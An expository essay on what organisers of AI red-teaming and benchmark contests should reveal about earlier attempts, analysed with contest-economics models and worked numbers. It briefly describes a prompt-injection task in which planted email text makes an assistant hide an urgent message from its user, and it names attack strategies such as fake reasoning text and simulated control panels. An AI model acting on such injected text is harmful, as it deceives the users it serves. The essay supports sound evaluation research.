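# Revealing earlier attempts in sequential AI red-teaming and benchmark competitions

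## What organisers can reveal and what they want from a contest

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it fail or break its rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. It follows the term through Cold War simulations to the red teams that the US National Security Agency used from the 1980s to probe classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

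Some of the biggest red-teaming exercises are public competitions. An organiser (whoever sets the rules and prizes) puts up one or more models, and testers, who may be individuals, teams or automated systems, try to break them. Each attack on a model is an attempt, and an attack that the judges accept as a success is a break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the British government's AI institute. In one of its tasks, an AI assistant checks a user's inbox, and the tester controls part of one marketing email. The tester scores a break if that text gets the assistant to mark an urgent deadline message as read and then give the user a summary that gives no sign of this. Over three weeks, 464 testers competed for a prize pool of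 $40,000, making 271,588 attempts on 13 models and achieving 8,648 breaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

In a benchmark competition, testers try to do a task well rather than make a system fail. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, writing from within the competition platform Kaggle, define such a contest as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. Each submission is one attempt. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) describes the usual format as an open phase followed by a final phase in which the organiser determines the winners. The open phase has a leaderboard, a discussion forum and a cap on submissions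 to prevent teams from working out the hidden answers by trial and error.

The attempts are parallel in the sense that no team waits for another, but they still happen one after another. People join on different days and try repeatedly; the Gray Swan figures come to about 585 attempts per tester. Organisers also split contests into waves or add a model halfway through, as Gray Swan did with GPT-5.1. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a work of economic theory, notes that contests may be sequential "by nature or by design". Designing a sequential contest is largely a matter of deciding what information to reveal. A tester who arrives on day ten and sees nothing of the first nine days is in much the same position as one who arrived on day one.

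### The scale of disclosure policies

A disclosure policy is the announced rule on what later testers see of earlier attempts, and when. The possible rules form a rough scale.

| What the organiser reveals | What a later tester learns | Released at once | Released after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the task, the rules and the prize | – | – |
| Number of attempts | How much testing the model has already faced | A running counter | A total after each wave |
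| Scores | Who leads, or which tasks have fallen | A live leaderboard | Standings at the end of a round |
| Summaries of methods | The type of attack or technique behind a result | Short write-ups during the contest | A list of strategies after it |
| Full attempts | The exact prompt, code or model | A public page for every entry | A dataset after the deadline |

Score disclosure means revealing only results, and content disclosure means revealing the attempts themselves, as prompts, code or written methods. Summaries are a weak form of content disclosure. Dziemian and colleagues published descriptions of 27 attack strategies, such as planting text that imitates the model's own reasoning, but did not publish most of the working attack texts.

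In a simultaneous contest, the least informative kind, nobody sees anyone else's effort before choosing their own. In a fully sequential contest, the most informative kind, each entrant sees all earlier efforts. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) describes the contests in between. The organiser chooses when to announce the total effort so far, and everyone who arrives between two announcements has the same information. Each further announcement splits one of these groups and makes the contest more informative. A red-teaming competition in three waves, with results released only between waves, falls between the two extremes.

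Hinnosaar's organiser announces effort, which real organisers rarely observe. A count of attempts comes closest to measuring it, while a leaderboard mixes effort with skill and luck. There is little research on such counts. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) models contestants who learn how many rivals they face before they decide how hard to work, and concludes that this knowledge may not change the outcome much. But a count of attempts can be more informative than a count of rivals. If a prize is still unclaimed after five thousand attempts, a newcomer can infer that the obvious attacks fail.

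An organiser who reveals anything also chooses when to reveal it. Delayed disclosure holds attempts or results back until a round, a contest or a fixed waiting period ends. *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, by Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, names three versions of score disclosure in a two-person race. In "daylight", a player hears at once that the opponent has made progress. In "darkness", the player hears nothing until the race is over. In a "silent period", news of the opponent comes only at a time fixed in advance. *Chasing Contests* (2024) similarly distinguishes a public contest, whose organiser announces the pursuing rival's first breakthrough immediately, from a hidden one, whose organiser announces only the final result.

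Two complications apply to the whole scale. First, testers know the policy before they start, so it can change what they do before anyone has seen anything. A tester who expects rivals to read a working attack the next day has a reason to hold it back. Second, the organiser controls only one channel. A coalition, meaning testers who share information or prizes and act as one, can disclose everything to each other in a contest that officially reveals nothing. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021) addressed this with a rule that banned private communication between groups and required that anything one group provided go to all of them.

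### What the organiser may want

How good a disclosure policy is depends on what the contest is for, and organisers often want several things at once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes two separate benefits of such competitions, which measure how robust current models are and supply attacks that improve later evaluations. Five goals recur among organisers.

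An organiser may want the **most total effort** on testing that the prize money will buy, because a model's survival is weak evidence of its robustness if nobody tried hard to break it. Economists have studied this goal most, because the total work or money that contestants put in is central to both research contests and lobbying.

**The single best attempt.** One strong attack can be worth more to an organiser than many weak ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Total effort and the quality of the best attempt can also move in opposite directions. In data on 9,661 software contests, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found that extra competitors reduced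 everyone's incentive to work but raised the chance that at least one would find an exceptionally good solution.

A developer who wants to repair a model needs testing to find many distinct kinds of failure. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the main objective of red-teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Testers usually call this coverage, meaning the share of distinct kinds of failure that testing has found. Majumdar and colleagues object on related grounds to treating red-teaming as a search for as many clever breaks as possible. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the ways a model can fail. Dziemian and colleagues report how many of their 37 preset tasks led a model to break at least once, which was 13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measures coverage of the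 organiser's list and leaves out failures that nobody thought to include.

Organisers want a fair ranking of testers because prizes, and sometimes recruitment, depend on it. Kennedy and colleagues describe an online exercise with 457 participants, whose 30 highest scorers formed the pool of testers for a later in-person exercise. If participants could have copied each other's prompts, a high score might have shown little more than how quickly someone read them.

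An organiser may want an unbiased estimate of a model's robustness, meaning one that is correct on average. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is breaks divided by attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this rate is meaningful only as an estimate of a quantity fixed in advance, namely the chance that an attack succeeds given a stated population of attacks, stated conditions and a stated criterion of success. Without that definition, rates of 65% for one set of attacks and 40% for another show only that the first set had the higher measured rate.

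A policy that serves one of these goals can damage another, as happened in a series of programming contests. *In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2016; first published in 2004) describes the week-long events that Gulley's employer, the software company MathWorks, ran from 1999 for users of its MATLAB language. The organisers scored every entry on arrival and displayed its code to everybody. Anyone could open the leading program, change a line and resubmit it under their own name, and a contestant who deleted one unused variable could take first place for a while. The leading program improved all week, and the winner was the joint work of dozens of people. But the format was a poor way to rank programmers. The discussion boards filled with quarrels over who deserved the credit, and Gulley grants that the ordinary closed format is good at finding the most talented individual. Variety probably suffered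 as well, since contestants would repeatedly modify one leading approach before a different one displaced it.

Gulley does not report a closed contest on the same problem, so we cannot tell from his account whether openness produced a better final program. The contests also offered no valuable prizes, and he thinks money would have spoiled them. An organiser who pays for breaks should therefore expect more hoarding than Gulley saw. But the conflict between goals does not depend on those details, and it arises even between goals that seem similar. In Hinnosaar's model, revealing all earlier effort always yields the most total effort but not always the highest single effort.

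### Three routes from disclosure to results

Disclosure can change testers' incentive to try, what later testers know, and what the final score measures. A live leaderboard can change all three at once, which is one reason raw results from real contests are hard to interpret.

A tester who sees a rival far ahead may give up. When later entrants reduce their effort because they have seen high effort from earlier ones, this is called the discouragement effect. Early entrants who foresee it may work harder to discourage those who follow. Most theory on the subject uses one of two models. In a Tullock contest, a tester's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, so a tester who supplies a fifth of the effort has a one-in-five chance of winning. In an all-pay contest, the tester who puts in the most effort always wins, and the losers get nothing for their effort.

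The evidence on incentives comes from solved versions of these models, laboratory experiments with paid subjects, and records of innovation contests, mostly without AI. It should apply to human red-teamers to the extent that they also weigh a prize against their time. But an automated tester spends whatever budget its operator gives it, so a leaderboard can discourage only the operator.

Later testers can learn from an earlier score that a break is possible, and from an earlier prompt how to achieve it. Mostagir and colleagues separate two effects that news of a rival's progress may have on the player who is behind: it may discourage them (the competition effect) or show them that the goal is feasible (the encouragement effect). Testers who see earlier prompts can adapt an attack, copy it to produce more breaks, or deliberately try different ones, which increases coverage.

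The Gray Swan data give some indication of how useful a single idea can be. One tester wrote all 63 near-identical attacks based on a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Under immediate content disclosure, the other 463 testers could have used the idea too. Theories of search and learning are relevant to this kind of reuse, as are open-code contests like Gulley's, but the closest evidence comes from experiments in which human or automated red-teamers attack actual models with and without access to earlier attacks.

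**Measurement.** Suppose that fresh ideas break a certain model once in 100 tries and that one particular template breaks it half the time. A thousand fresh attempts produce about 10 breaks, a success rate of 1%. The organiser then publishes the template, and 200 of the next thousand attempts use it. Those yield about 100 breaks and the other 800 about 8, so the rate rises to 10.8% even though the model has not changed. If real attackers trade templates, the higher rate may describe the danger better. Chouldechova and colleagues' demand for a stated population of attacks applies here, because a disclosure policy helps determine which population the contest samples. The same problem arises when an organiser compares a model present from the start with one added later, because testers have already had practice when they attack the later one.

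In benchmark competitions the corresponding worry is adaptive overfitting, meaning gains on a test set that come from repeated feedback on it rather than real improvement. Leaked test data does similar damage, and Sculley and colleagues would treat an evaluation as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Records of benchmark competitions are especially useful here because the organiser can compare the public leaderboard with scores on data that no team has seen. Red-teaming organisers have no equivalent unseen data, but they can run a fixed set of old attacks against every model, as Dziemian and colleagues did with 2,679 of theirs. Most of that set came from attacks on the less robust models, and the ranking it gives differs in places from the one in the live contest.

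## Theory: revealing how much effort earlier entrants made

Economists have most completely solved the case in which later testers see only how much effort earlier ones made. Two models of this case have opposite implications for whether to reveal effort. In a Tullock contest, where more effort raises the chance of winning, revealing effort increases the testers' total effort. In an all-pay contest, where the greatest effort wins for certain, revealing it can leave no tester with a reason to work.

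### Three testers and one prize

Toomas Hinnosaar's *Optimal Sequential Contests*, in the version published in 2024, considers identical contestants who arrive in a known order and compete for one prize. Each chooses an effort once, on arrival. Let the prize be worth 1, let a unit of effort cost 1, and let X be everybody's effort added together. Contestant i then expects a payoff of

xᵢ/X − xᵢ

which is the chance of winning minus the cost of trying. If the prize is $10,000, an effort of 0.1 means $1,000 worth of the contestant's time.

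Suppose three testers compete without seeing what the others do. In equilibrium, where no tester could gain by changing only their own effort, each puts in an effort of 2/9, or about 0.222, for a total of 2/3. With n such testers, the total is (n − 1)/n.

When each tester can see the effort of everyone before them, the usual way to solve the game is to work backwards. This means finding the third tester's best reply to any earlier effort, substituting it into the second tester's problem, and then solving the first tester's. The second tester's best reply already contains square roots inside cube roots, and with more testers there is generally no explicit formula. Hinnosaar instead starts with any final total X and defines fₜ(X) as the effort that must already have been in place after period t if everyone still to come chooses their best reply.

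After the third tester moves, total effort is at its final level X, so f₃(X) = X. Before moving, the third tester sees a total of X₂ and chooses how much effort to add, X − X₂, which brings the total to X. The third tester's payoff is (X − X₂)/X − (X − X₂), which is highest when X₂ = X², so f₂(X) = X². For example, if total effort ends at 0.8, it must have been 0.64 before the third tester moved.

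The second tester faces the same kind of problem, and their best choice satisfies f₁(X) = f₂(X) − f₂′(X) · X(1 − X), where f₂′ is the slope of f₂. The right side is X² − 2X · X(1 − X), which simplifies to X²(2X − 1). Applying the rule again for the first tester gives f₀(X) = X²(6X² − 6X + 1). No effort precedes the first tester's, so f₀(X) must equal zero. The largest solution is X = 1/2 + 1/(2√3), about 0.789, and Hinnosaar proves that the largest solution is always the equilibrium. Each tester's effort is the difference between consecutive f values. At this total, f₁ is 0.359, f₂ is 0.622 and f₃ is 0.789, so the three efforts are 0.359, 0.263 and 0.167.

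The same rule handles any disclosure policy:

fₜ₋₁(X) = fₜ(X) − nₜ · fₜ′(X) · X(1 − X)

Here nₜ is the number of testers who arrive between the same two announcements. If the organiser reveals only the first tester's effort, the other two form one group, so n₂ = 2. Then f₁(X) = X − 2X(1 − X) = 2X² − X, and f₀(X) = X²(4X − 3), which is zero at X = 0.75.

| What the organiser reveals | First tester | Second tester | Third tester | Total effort | Total payoff |
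|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| The first effort, to both later testers | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| The first two efforts, to the third tester only | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Every effort, at once | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.167 | 0.789 | 0.211 |

With three testers and a $10,000 prize, full disclosure increases the work the organiser gets by 18%, from about $6,670 to $7,890. Disclosure would add nothing with two testers, since each puts in 25% of the prize's value whether or not the second sees the first's effort. Three is the smallest number of testers for which the order of moves makes a difference, so the laboratory study *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) uses groups of three.

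### Why visible effort raises the total

The third tester's best reply to a combined earlier effort of X₂ is √X₂ − X₂. This rises until X₂ reaches 0.25 and then falls, so more early effort encourages the last tester below that point and discourages them above it. In the two-tester contest, the first tester's effort is exactly at the turning point, which is why disclosure makes no difference there. In the three-tester contest, the first two testers' combined effort is 0.622, well above 0.25. At that level, a small increase in early effort reduces the third tester's effort by about 37% of the increase.

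In equilibrium, each extra dollar of early effort must deter less than a dollar of later effort, for a reason that does not depend on these numbers. We can write a tester's payoff as xᵢ(1/X − 1), which rises with the tester's own effort xᵢ and falls with total effort X. If the second tester could add a dollar of effort and deter more than a dollar of the third's, their own effort would rise and the total would fall. Both changes would raise their payoff, so they would keep adding effort until this was no longer possible.

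That argument covers one tester and the next. In a longer contest, a new announcement also affects testers further away in the sequence, who react to the reactions. Hinnosaar's information theorem accounts for these effects by counting who sees whom. S₁ is the number of testers. S₂ is the number of pairs in which one tester sees the other's effort. S₃ is the number of chains in which one tester sees a second who has seen a third, and so on for longer chains. According to the theorem, total effort goes up whenever at least one of these counts goes up and none goes down. For three testers, the counts (S₁, S₂, S₃) are (3, 0, 0) with no disclosure, (3, 2, 0) with one announcement and (3, 3, 1) with full disclosure.

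Direct observations affect effort most, but longer chains of influence matter too. If three testers go first and four follow, there are 12 direct observations. If the same seven testers go in groups of one, one and five, there are only 11, but there are also five chains in which the first tester influences someone in the last group through the second tester. The second arrangement produces slightly more effort, 0.951 against 0.943.

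The counts also explain why an organiser who can make only a few announcements should space them evenly. With twelve testers and one announcement after the first tester, eleven people each see one person's effort, which makes 11 pairs. If the announcement comes halfway, six people each see six people's efforts, which makes 36. The recursion gives a total effort of 0.917 with no announcement, 0.955 with the early one and 0.978 with the halfway one. Two announcements that split the testers into three waves of four raise the total to 0.992. The total is the same whether the lone tester comes first or last, because both orders give 11 pairs.

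The effect looks very large when measured in testers. Ten testers working simultaneously, without seeing each other's effort, produce a total effort of 0.9, while four working in sequence produce 0.908. Five in sequence produce 0.959, just above the 0.958 from 24 working simultaneously, and fourteen in sequence produce more than 16,000 working simultaneously. This happens because total effort approaches its ceiling of 1, above which testers would be spending more than the prize is worth, much faster in a sequential contest. With n testers, the shortfall is 1/n in a simultaneous contest and about 1/2ⁿ in a long sequential one, where each additional tester roughly halves it.

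The gain in effort is much smaller, because the same ceiling limits it. With five testers, effort rises from 0.8 to 0.959 of the maximum, which is a useful gain. But if the 464 testers in the Gray Swan competition had been identical contestants in this model, they would have produced 463/464 of the maximum without seeing any earlier effort, and no disclosure policy could have added more than about 0.2%. The theorem therefore matters most for an organiser who commissions a few expert teams. A public competition may be similar if only a few entrants have a serious chance of winning the prize.

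Effort in a long sequential contest is also very uneven. The first tester contributes about half of the total, the second about a quarter, the third about an eighth, and so on. The late testers do almost nothing, but they would find it worthwhile to work if the early testers did less, and this threat keeps the early testers working.

Economists also use the term "discouragement effect" for a different claim, that inequality between contestants makes them work less. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2021) found no robust theoretical basis for this claim, at least in contests where everyone moves at once. In some standard models, inequality can raise total effort. This criticism doesn't apply to Hinnosaar's result, because his contestants are identical except for when they arrive.

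### What the higher total costs

An organiser who cares about something other than total effort may prefer to reveal less. In *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, Hinnosaar considers eight quantities someone might want to raise or lower, such as the highest effort, the lowest payoff and the gap between contestants. Full disclosure is best for some of these goals and worst for others.

With three testers, the highest single effort is 0.375 when the organiser reveals only the first tester's effort, and 0.359 under full disclosure. Revealing the second tester's effort as well raises total effort, so each unit of the first tester's effort adds less to their chance of winning, but it also gives the first tester a new way to discourage the third, by influencing the second. In a Tullock contest, the first effect is larger. For contests of three to twelve people, the highest single effort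 comes from having one person go first and the rest follow in pairs, with an announcement after each pair.

I would not build a competition around that last result, and neither does Hinnosaar.

With an exponential payoff function instead of the Tullock one, the order reverses, and full disclosure gives the higher top effort (0.3714 against 0.3698). The finding that a single tester should go first holds more generally.

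The last tester's effort falls by a quarter as disclosure increases, from 0.222 when nobody sees anything to 0.188 when the first effort is public and 0.167 under full disclosure. Hinnosaar shows that hiding everything always gives the highest minimum effort, and gives the example of a school that wants every pupil to learn, not just a high average. A red-teaming organiser who wants coverage is in a similar position if each tester brings different skills. For example, the only tester who knows about attacks in Welsh may reveal more with half the effort than somebody else would with double.

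Full disclosure also lowers testers' payoffs, because they do more work for the same prize. Their combined payoff, 1 − X, falls from 0.333 with no disclosure to 0.211 with full disclosure. With a $10,000 prize, each tester expects to net $1,111 under no disclosure. Under full disclosure, the first, second and third testers expect $962, $704 and $447, so even the first is worse off. The model takes the number of entrants as given, but a real tester who expects $447 might not enter.

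A contest with full disclosure is also a poor way to rank people. The three testers are equally able by assumption, yet the first wins with probability 46%, the second with 33% and the third with 21%. Anyone who used the result for recruitment would mostly be selecting people for entering early.

### When later testers have the advantage

*Contests with sequential entry and incomplete information* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using a model that differs in two ways. The highest effort always wins, and testers differ in ability, with each knowing only their own. For a tester with ability a, between 0 and 1, an effort of b costs b/a, so the same effort costs a weaker tester more. A later tester who matches the best earlier effort wins.

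Two testers have abilities a₁ and a₂, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In the first case, the second tester sees the first one's effort, b. Matching it costs b/a₂ and wins a prize worth 1, so the second tester matches whenever a₂ is above b. The first tester wins only if a₂ is below b, which happens with probability b, so their expected payoff is b − b/a₁. Since a₁ is below 1, any positive effort costs more than its expected gain, and the first tester does best by making no effort. The second tester then takes the prize by matching an effort of zero, so total effort is zero.

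If the efforts are hidden, a tester of ability a exerts effort a²/2. To check this, suppose that your rival follows that rule and you choose the effort that a tester of ability z would choose. You win if your rival's ability is below z, which has probability z, and your effort reduces your payoff by z²/(2a). Your expected payoff, z − z²/(2a), is highest at z = a, so you do best by following the rule too. The average of a² over uniform abilities is 1/3, so each tester exerts 1/6 on average and expected total effort is 1/3, compared with zero when the first effort is revealed.

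The collapse to zero happens only in cases like this one. Deng and colleagues show that every tester before the last group stays idle if the distribution of abilities is uniform or convex, which means that strong rivals are relatively common. If weak rivals are common enough (a concave distribution), early testers do work, because there is a decent chance that no later tester will find it worthwhile to match their effort. Suppose that the probability of an ability below a is √a, so that half of all testers are below 0.25. A first tester whose effort will be visible chooses the effort b that maximises √b − b/a, which is a²/4. Expected total effort is about 0.08 if the second tester sees the first tester's effort, which is still only half the roughly 0.17 expected if neither sees the other's effort.

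Revealing the first tester's effort also gives the second tester most of the combined payoff. In this example, the first tester expects a payoff of 0.08 and the second 0.72, against 0.33 each if the efforts are hidden. Deng and colleagues prove that later testers have this advantage for any number of testers and any arrangement of groups. Testers in a later group never do worse on average than those in an earlier one, and they do strictly better if anyone in the later group has a reason to work.

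The proof uses a thought experiment in which a later tester ignores what the previous tester did and copies that person's strategy, meaning the rule that turns ability into effort. The earlier tester would gain from this, because a later tester, with fewer rivals still to come, normally competes harder. The copier would do at least as well as the person copied. The later tester's real strategy must do at least as well as copying, or they would copy. The later tester therefore earns more.

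For the organiser, the contrast with Hinnosaar's model is clearest when testers arrive in waves. Twelve testers who see nothing of each other's efforts, and whose abilities are drawn from a uniform distribution, produce an expected total effort of 11/13, or 0.846. If they are split into three waves of four, with an announcement after each of the first two waves, those two waves make no effort and the last four testers compete among themselves, producing 0.6. The same two announcements raised the total in Hinnosaar's contest from 0.917 to 0.992, though only the direction of the change can be compared between the models, not the levels. More generally, Deng and colleagues combine their results with a theorem by Zhang and conclude that the simultaneous contest gives the most expected total effort under a standard condition on the distribution of abilities, which the uniform distribution meets.

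Revealing the first tester's effort also lowers the expected highest effort. In the example with two uniform testers, the higher of the two efforts averages 1/4 when both are hidden and zero when the first is visible. Jian, Li and Liu (2017), in *Simultaneous versus sequential all-pay auctions*, use a model that also has private abilities and find that the expected highest effort is greater when contestants choose simultaneously.

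### Which assumption causes the reversal

The two models differ in how the organiser picks a winner and in what testers know about each other. The first difference explains most of their disagreement. In a Tullock contest, a tester who works hard keeps some chance of winning whatever the others do, and each unit of a later rival's effort adds less to that rival's chance of winning. In an all-pay contest, a later tester who can match an early effort wins the whole prize, so a higher early effort can lead a strong rival to work harder.

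We can see this by removing the private information. Suppose that two testers have an ability of 1 and both know it. The second will match any visible effort below 1, and an effort of 1 offsets the full value of the prize. The first tester therefore cannot make a profit, even with no uncertainty about the rival. Private information adds the possibility that the rival is too weak to respond, and the distribution of abilities determines whether that possibility justifies the effort.

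Dechenaux and a co-author find a similar pattern. They compare the Tullock and all-pay rules in a contest where one player may learn the other's move through a leak and revise their own. In equilibrium, the leak has no effect on expected spending under the Tullock rule, but under the all-pay rule expected spending falls as the leak becomes more likely.

Deng and colleagues show that later movers keep their advantage whatever fraction of their costs losers must pay, even if it is zero. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the all-pay feature, which could keep early testers out for fear of paying and losing.

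### Which model an AI contest resembles

If a prize goes to the best attack and luck makes every attempt equally likely to be the best, a tester's chance of winning is their share of all attempts, which is the Tullock rule. A red-teaming contest where success depends mostly on trying many things is therefore close to Hinnosaar's model, provided later testers see only how many attempts others have made. Showing a running count of attempts in such a contest should do no harm and may raise effort a little.

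If a live leaderboard shows final points and the prize goes to whoever has the most, a late tester knows exactly what it takes to win and whether they can manage it. This is much closer to the model of Deng and colleagues. The model's assumption about ability also fits better, since testers usually know more about their own skill than about a stranger's. Many benchmark competitions fall in between. Their final ranking uses data that the public leaderboard does not cover, so a team that narrowly passes the visible leader may still lose. The theory alone suggests that a leaderboard with exact and final scores is the form of effort disclosure most likely to backfire.

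Neither model handles repeated attempts well. In both, each tester chooses an effort only once, whereas a real tester who loses the lead can try again. Hinnosaar argues that allowing repeated attempts would not change his result, because early testers want others to see their effort and have no reason to delay it. Deng and colleagues are more cautious about their own model, because each later addition of effort would reveal something about a tester's ability, a problem they leave unsolved. The prediction that early testers will do nothing is therefore most reliable for contests where each team submits once, and much less reliable for a three-week competition with unlimited attempts.

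Differences between testers also complicate Hinnosaar's argument. He notes that if contestants differ, an early one may find it worthwhile to keep later ones out entirely, and then it matters who comes first. A well-known expert team that opens a contest with a visible burst of work might deter the newcomers the organiser hoped to attract. Hinnosaar also assumes that announcements show earlier effort with certainty, and he warns that less reliable ones may weaken early testers' power to discourage later ones. A count of attempts is a noisy measure of effort, since a thousand automated variations on one prompt may take less work than ten careful attacks.

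The most important limitation of both models is that later testers see how much effort earlier testers made but not their ideas. Deng and colleagues mention Taskcn, a crowdsourcing platform where participants can look at earlier submissions, and vaccine developers who could build on the work of pioneers. But in their model a later entrant learns only the highest effort so far, and matching it is as hard as if nobody had done it before. In Hinnosaar's model, likewise, seeing 500 earlier attempts makes a tester no better at attacking the system. The 18% gain in the three-tester example is a gain in hours worked, and the testers could spend all of those hours on the same kind of attack. Once an organiser publishes working prompts, a later tester may be able to match an earlier result by copying and pasting, which neither model allows for.

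## Theory: revealing what earlier entrants tried and found

A published attack can save later testers a search, but it can also give them a reason to stop searching. Suppose a model can be attacked in ten ways, such as role-play or encoded text. Each of these families of attack contains exactly one failure, and one try at a family finds it. Ten testers arrive in turn, with one try each. The organiser wants to maximise coverage, the number of the ten failures that the testers find between them.

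| What later testers see | What guides their choice | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance, with every family equally likely | 6.5 on average |
| Nothing | Habit, with half of all picks going to one familiar family | 4.9 on average |
| Every earlier attempt | Pay for new failures only | 10 |
| Every earlier attempt | Pay for any success | As few as 1 |

If ten testers each pick one of ten attack families blindly and evenly, the chance that they all miss a given family is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so on average they find 65% of the failures. Real testers favour some attacks over others. If half of all picks go to one familiar attack and the rest are spread evenly, somebody almost certainly finds that failure, but each of the other nine has a 56% chance of being missed.

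Full disclosure produces the best result under one payment rule and the worst under another. If the organiser pays only for new failures, each tester reads the list and picks a family that is not on it. If the organiser pays for any success, the second tester can earn the payment by repeating the first tester's attack, whereas an untried family might contain no failures. The other eight testers can reason the same way and repeat the attack too.

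The results also depend on whether the organiser publishes successful or unsuccessful attempts. Suppose instead that only one of the ten families contains a failure. Publishing successes no longer helps, because the first success ends the search, and ten blind testers find the failure 65% of the time. Publishing unsuccessful attempts lets each tester rule out the families already tried, so ten testers are certain to find it. Real red-teaming looks more like this second case, since about 97% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition failed.

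Some attacks take several steps to build. Suppose an attack needs three steps, each useless without the ones before it, and each try has a 1/4 chance of finding the next step. Twelve testers with one try each complete the attack 61% of the time if they share every step they find. If they share nothing, they never complete it, because nobody can find three steps in one try. Longer turns would help only a little. Four testers with three tries each who share nothing complete it 6% of the time.

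All of this assumes that the testers do the work and are honest. The formal models are about whether people competing for a prize would keep searching and whether they would tell anyone what they had found.

### Dead ends that nobody reports

In a winner-takes-all race, a tester who learns that an approach is hopeless gains if rivals keep trying it. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, study two firms that start on the same risky line of research, which will either pay well or be a dead end. Each firm can switch to a safer line that pays less, but cannot switch back. Successes are public, as patents are, but neither firm can see what the other is working on or whether it has hit a dead end.

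A firm that discovers a dead end therefore switches quietly, which causes two kinds of waste. Its rival may keep working on a line of research that the first firm knows is worthless, or may abandon a good line too early because a long silence could mean that the first firm found a dead end and left. In this model, early abandonment never happens when information is public, and when it does happen, the less productive firm always leaves first.

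A firm gains nothing from concealing a dead end if the safe line is worthless, but it strictly prefers concealment as soon as the safe line has any value. Akcigit and Liu's numerical results suggest that even slight competition on the safe line causes a large loss.

Akcigit and Liu contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. Twenty-seven people posted more than 800 comments, including many mistakes and false starts, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to nobody having to repeat a failed idea. Andrew Wiles, by contrast, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not suspect what he was doing. The two cases differ in many ways besides secrecy, so the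 comparison is more an illustration of the argument than a test of it.

In Akcigit and Liu's remedy, a third party collects instalments from both firms and rewards whichever reports a dead end, with payments set so that each firm wants to take part and report without delay. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, in *Rewarding Failure*, argue similarly from intellectual property law that failed research raises the odds of later success, so society gains if firms disclose their failures.

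An AI red-teaming organiser is in a better position than a patent office to reveal failed attempts. If every attempt passes through the organiser's platform, the organiser already has the failures and can publish them without anyone's consent beyond the contest rules. Paying for failures would also be unwise, because a tester can produce a thousand useless prompts in an afternoon, whereas finding a dead end in Akcigit and Liu's model takes research.

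The assumption that failure rules out an approach fits AI testing worst. Language models usually respond with some randomness, and small changes in wording can affect the result. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row. If an organiser lists it as a failure and later testers skip it, disclosure keeps a real weakness hidden. A useful record of failures would therefore need to show how many times testers tried each approach and how much they varied it.

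### When news of failure makes testers quit

Reports of failure help testers who have something else to try. If everyone is looking for the same break, and it may not exist, such reports mainly give them a reason to stop.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies an organiser who wants one specific innovation and has no use for a second copy. Nobody knows at the start whether the innovation is possible. The organiser chooses whether to announce successes at once or hide them until the end, and whether to give the whole prize to the first person to succeed or split it among everyone who succeeds by the deadline.

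They begin with a case of two contestants and two rounds. In our numerical example, two testers compete for $10,000. There is a 50% chance that the break is possible, and if it is, a tester who works for a round has a 60% chance of finding it. A round costs each tester $900. Both work in the first round because the expected winnings easily cover the cost. The table gives the expected winnings from a second round for a tester who failed in the first and has not heard of the rival succeeding.

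| Are successes public? | Who gets the prize? | Expected winnings from round two | Worth $900? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The first to succeed | $579 | No |
| Yes | Everyone who succeeds | $579 | No |
| No | The first to succeed | $480 | No |
| No | Everyone who succeeds | $994 | Yes |

In the public contests, a tester who hears nothing knows that the rival failed too. Two failures reduce the probability that the break is possible from 50% to about 14%. A tester who succeeded now would win $7,000 on average, because the rival might succeed in the same round and take half. The expected winnings from another attempt are therefore 0.138 × 0.6 × $7,000, or $579. Even a tester who knew that the rival had given up would expect only $828.

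Hiding the rival's result leaves the tester more optimistic, but under winner-takes-all that optimism is worth nothing, because the prize is gone if the rival has secretly succeeded. The tester can win only if the rival failed, which has an 83% chance, so the $579 falls to $480.

If results are hidden and the prize is shared, a second round is worth more to a tester when the rival has already succeeded. There is a 17% chance of this, in which case a break is certainly possible and the tester has a 60% chance of winning half the prize, for an expected value of $3,000. Otherwise, the second round is worth $579, as before. The weighted average is $994, so both testers continue, and the probability that they find a break if one exists rises from 84% to 97%.

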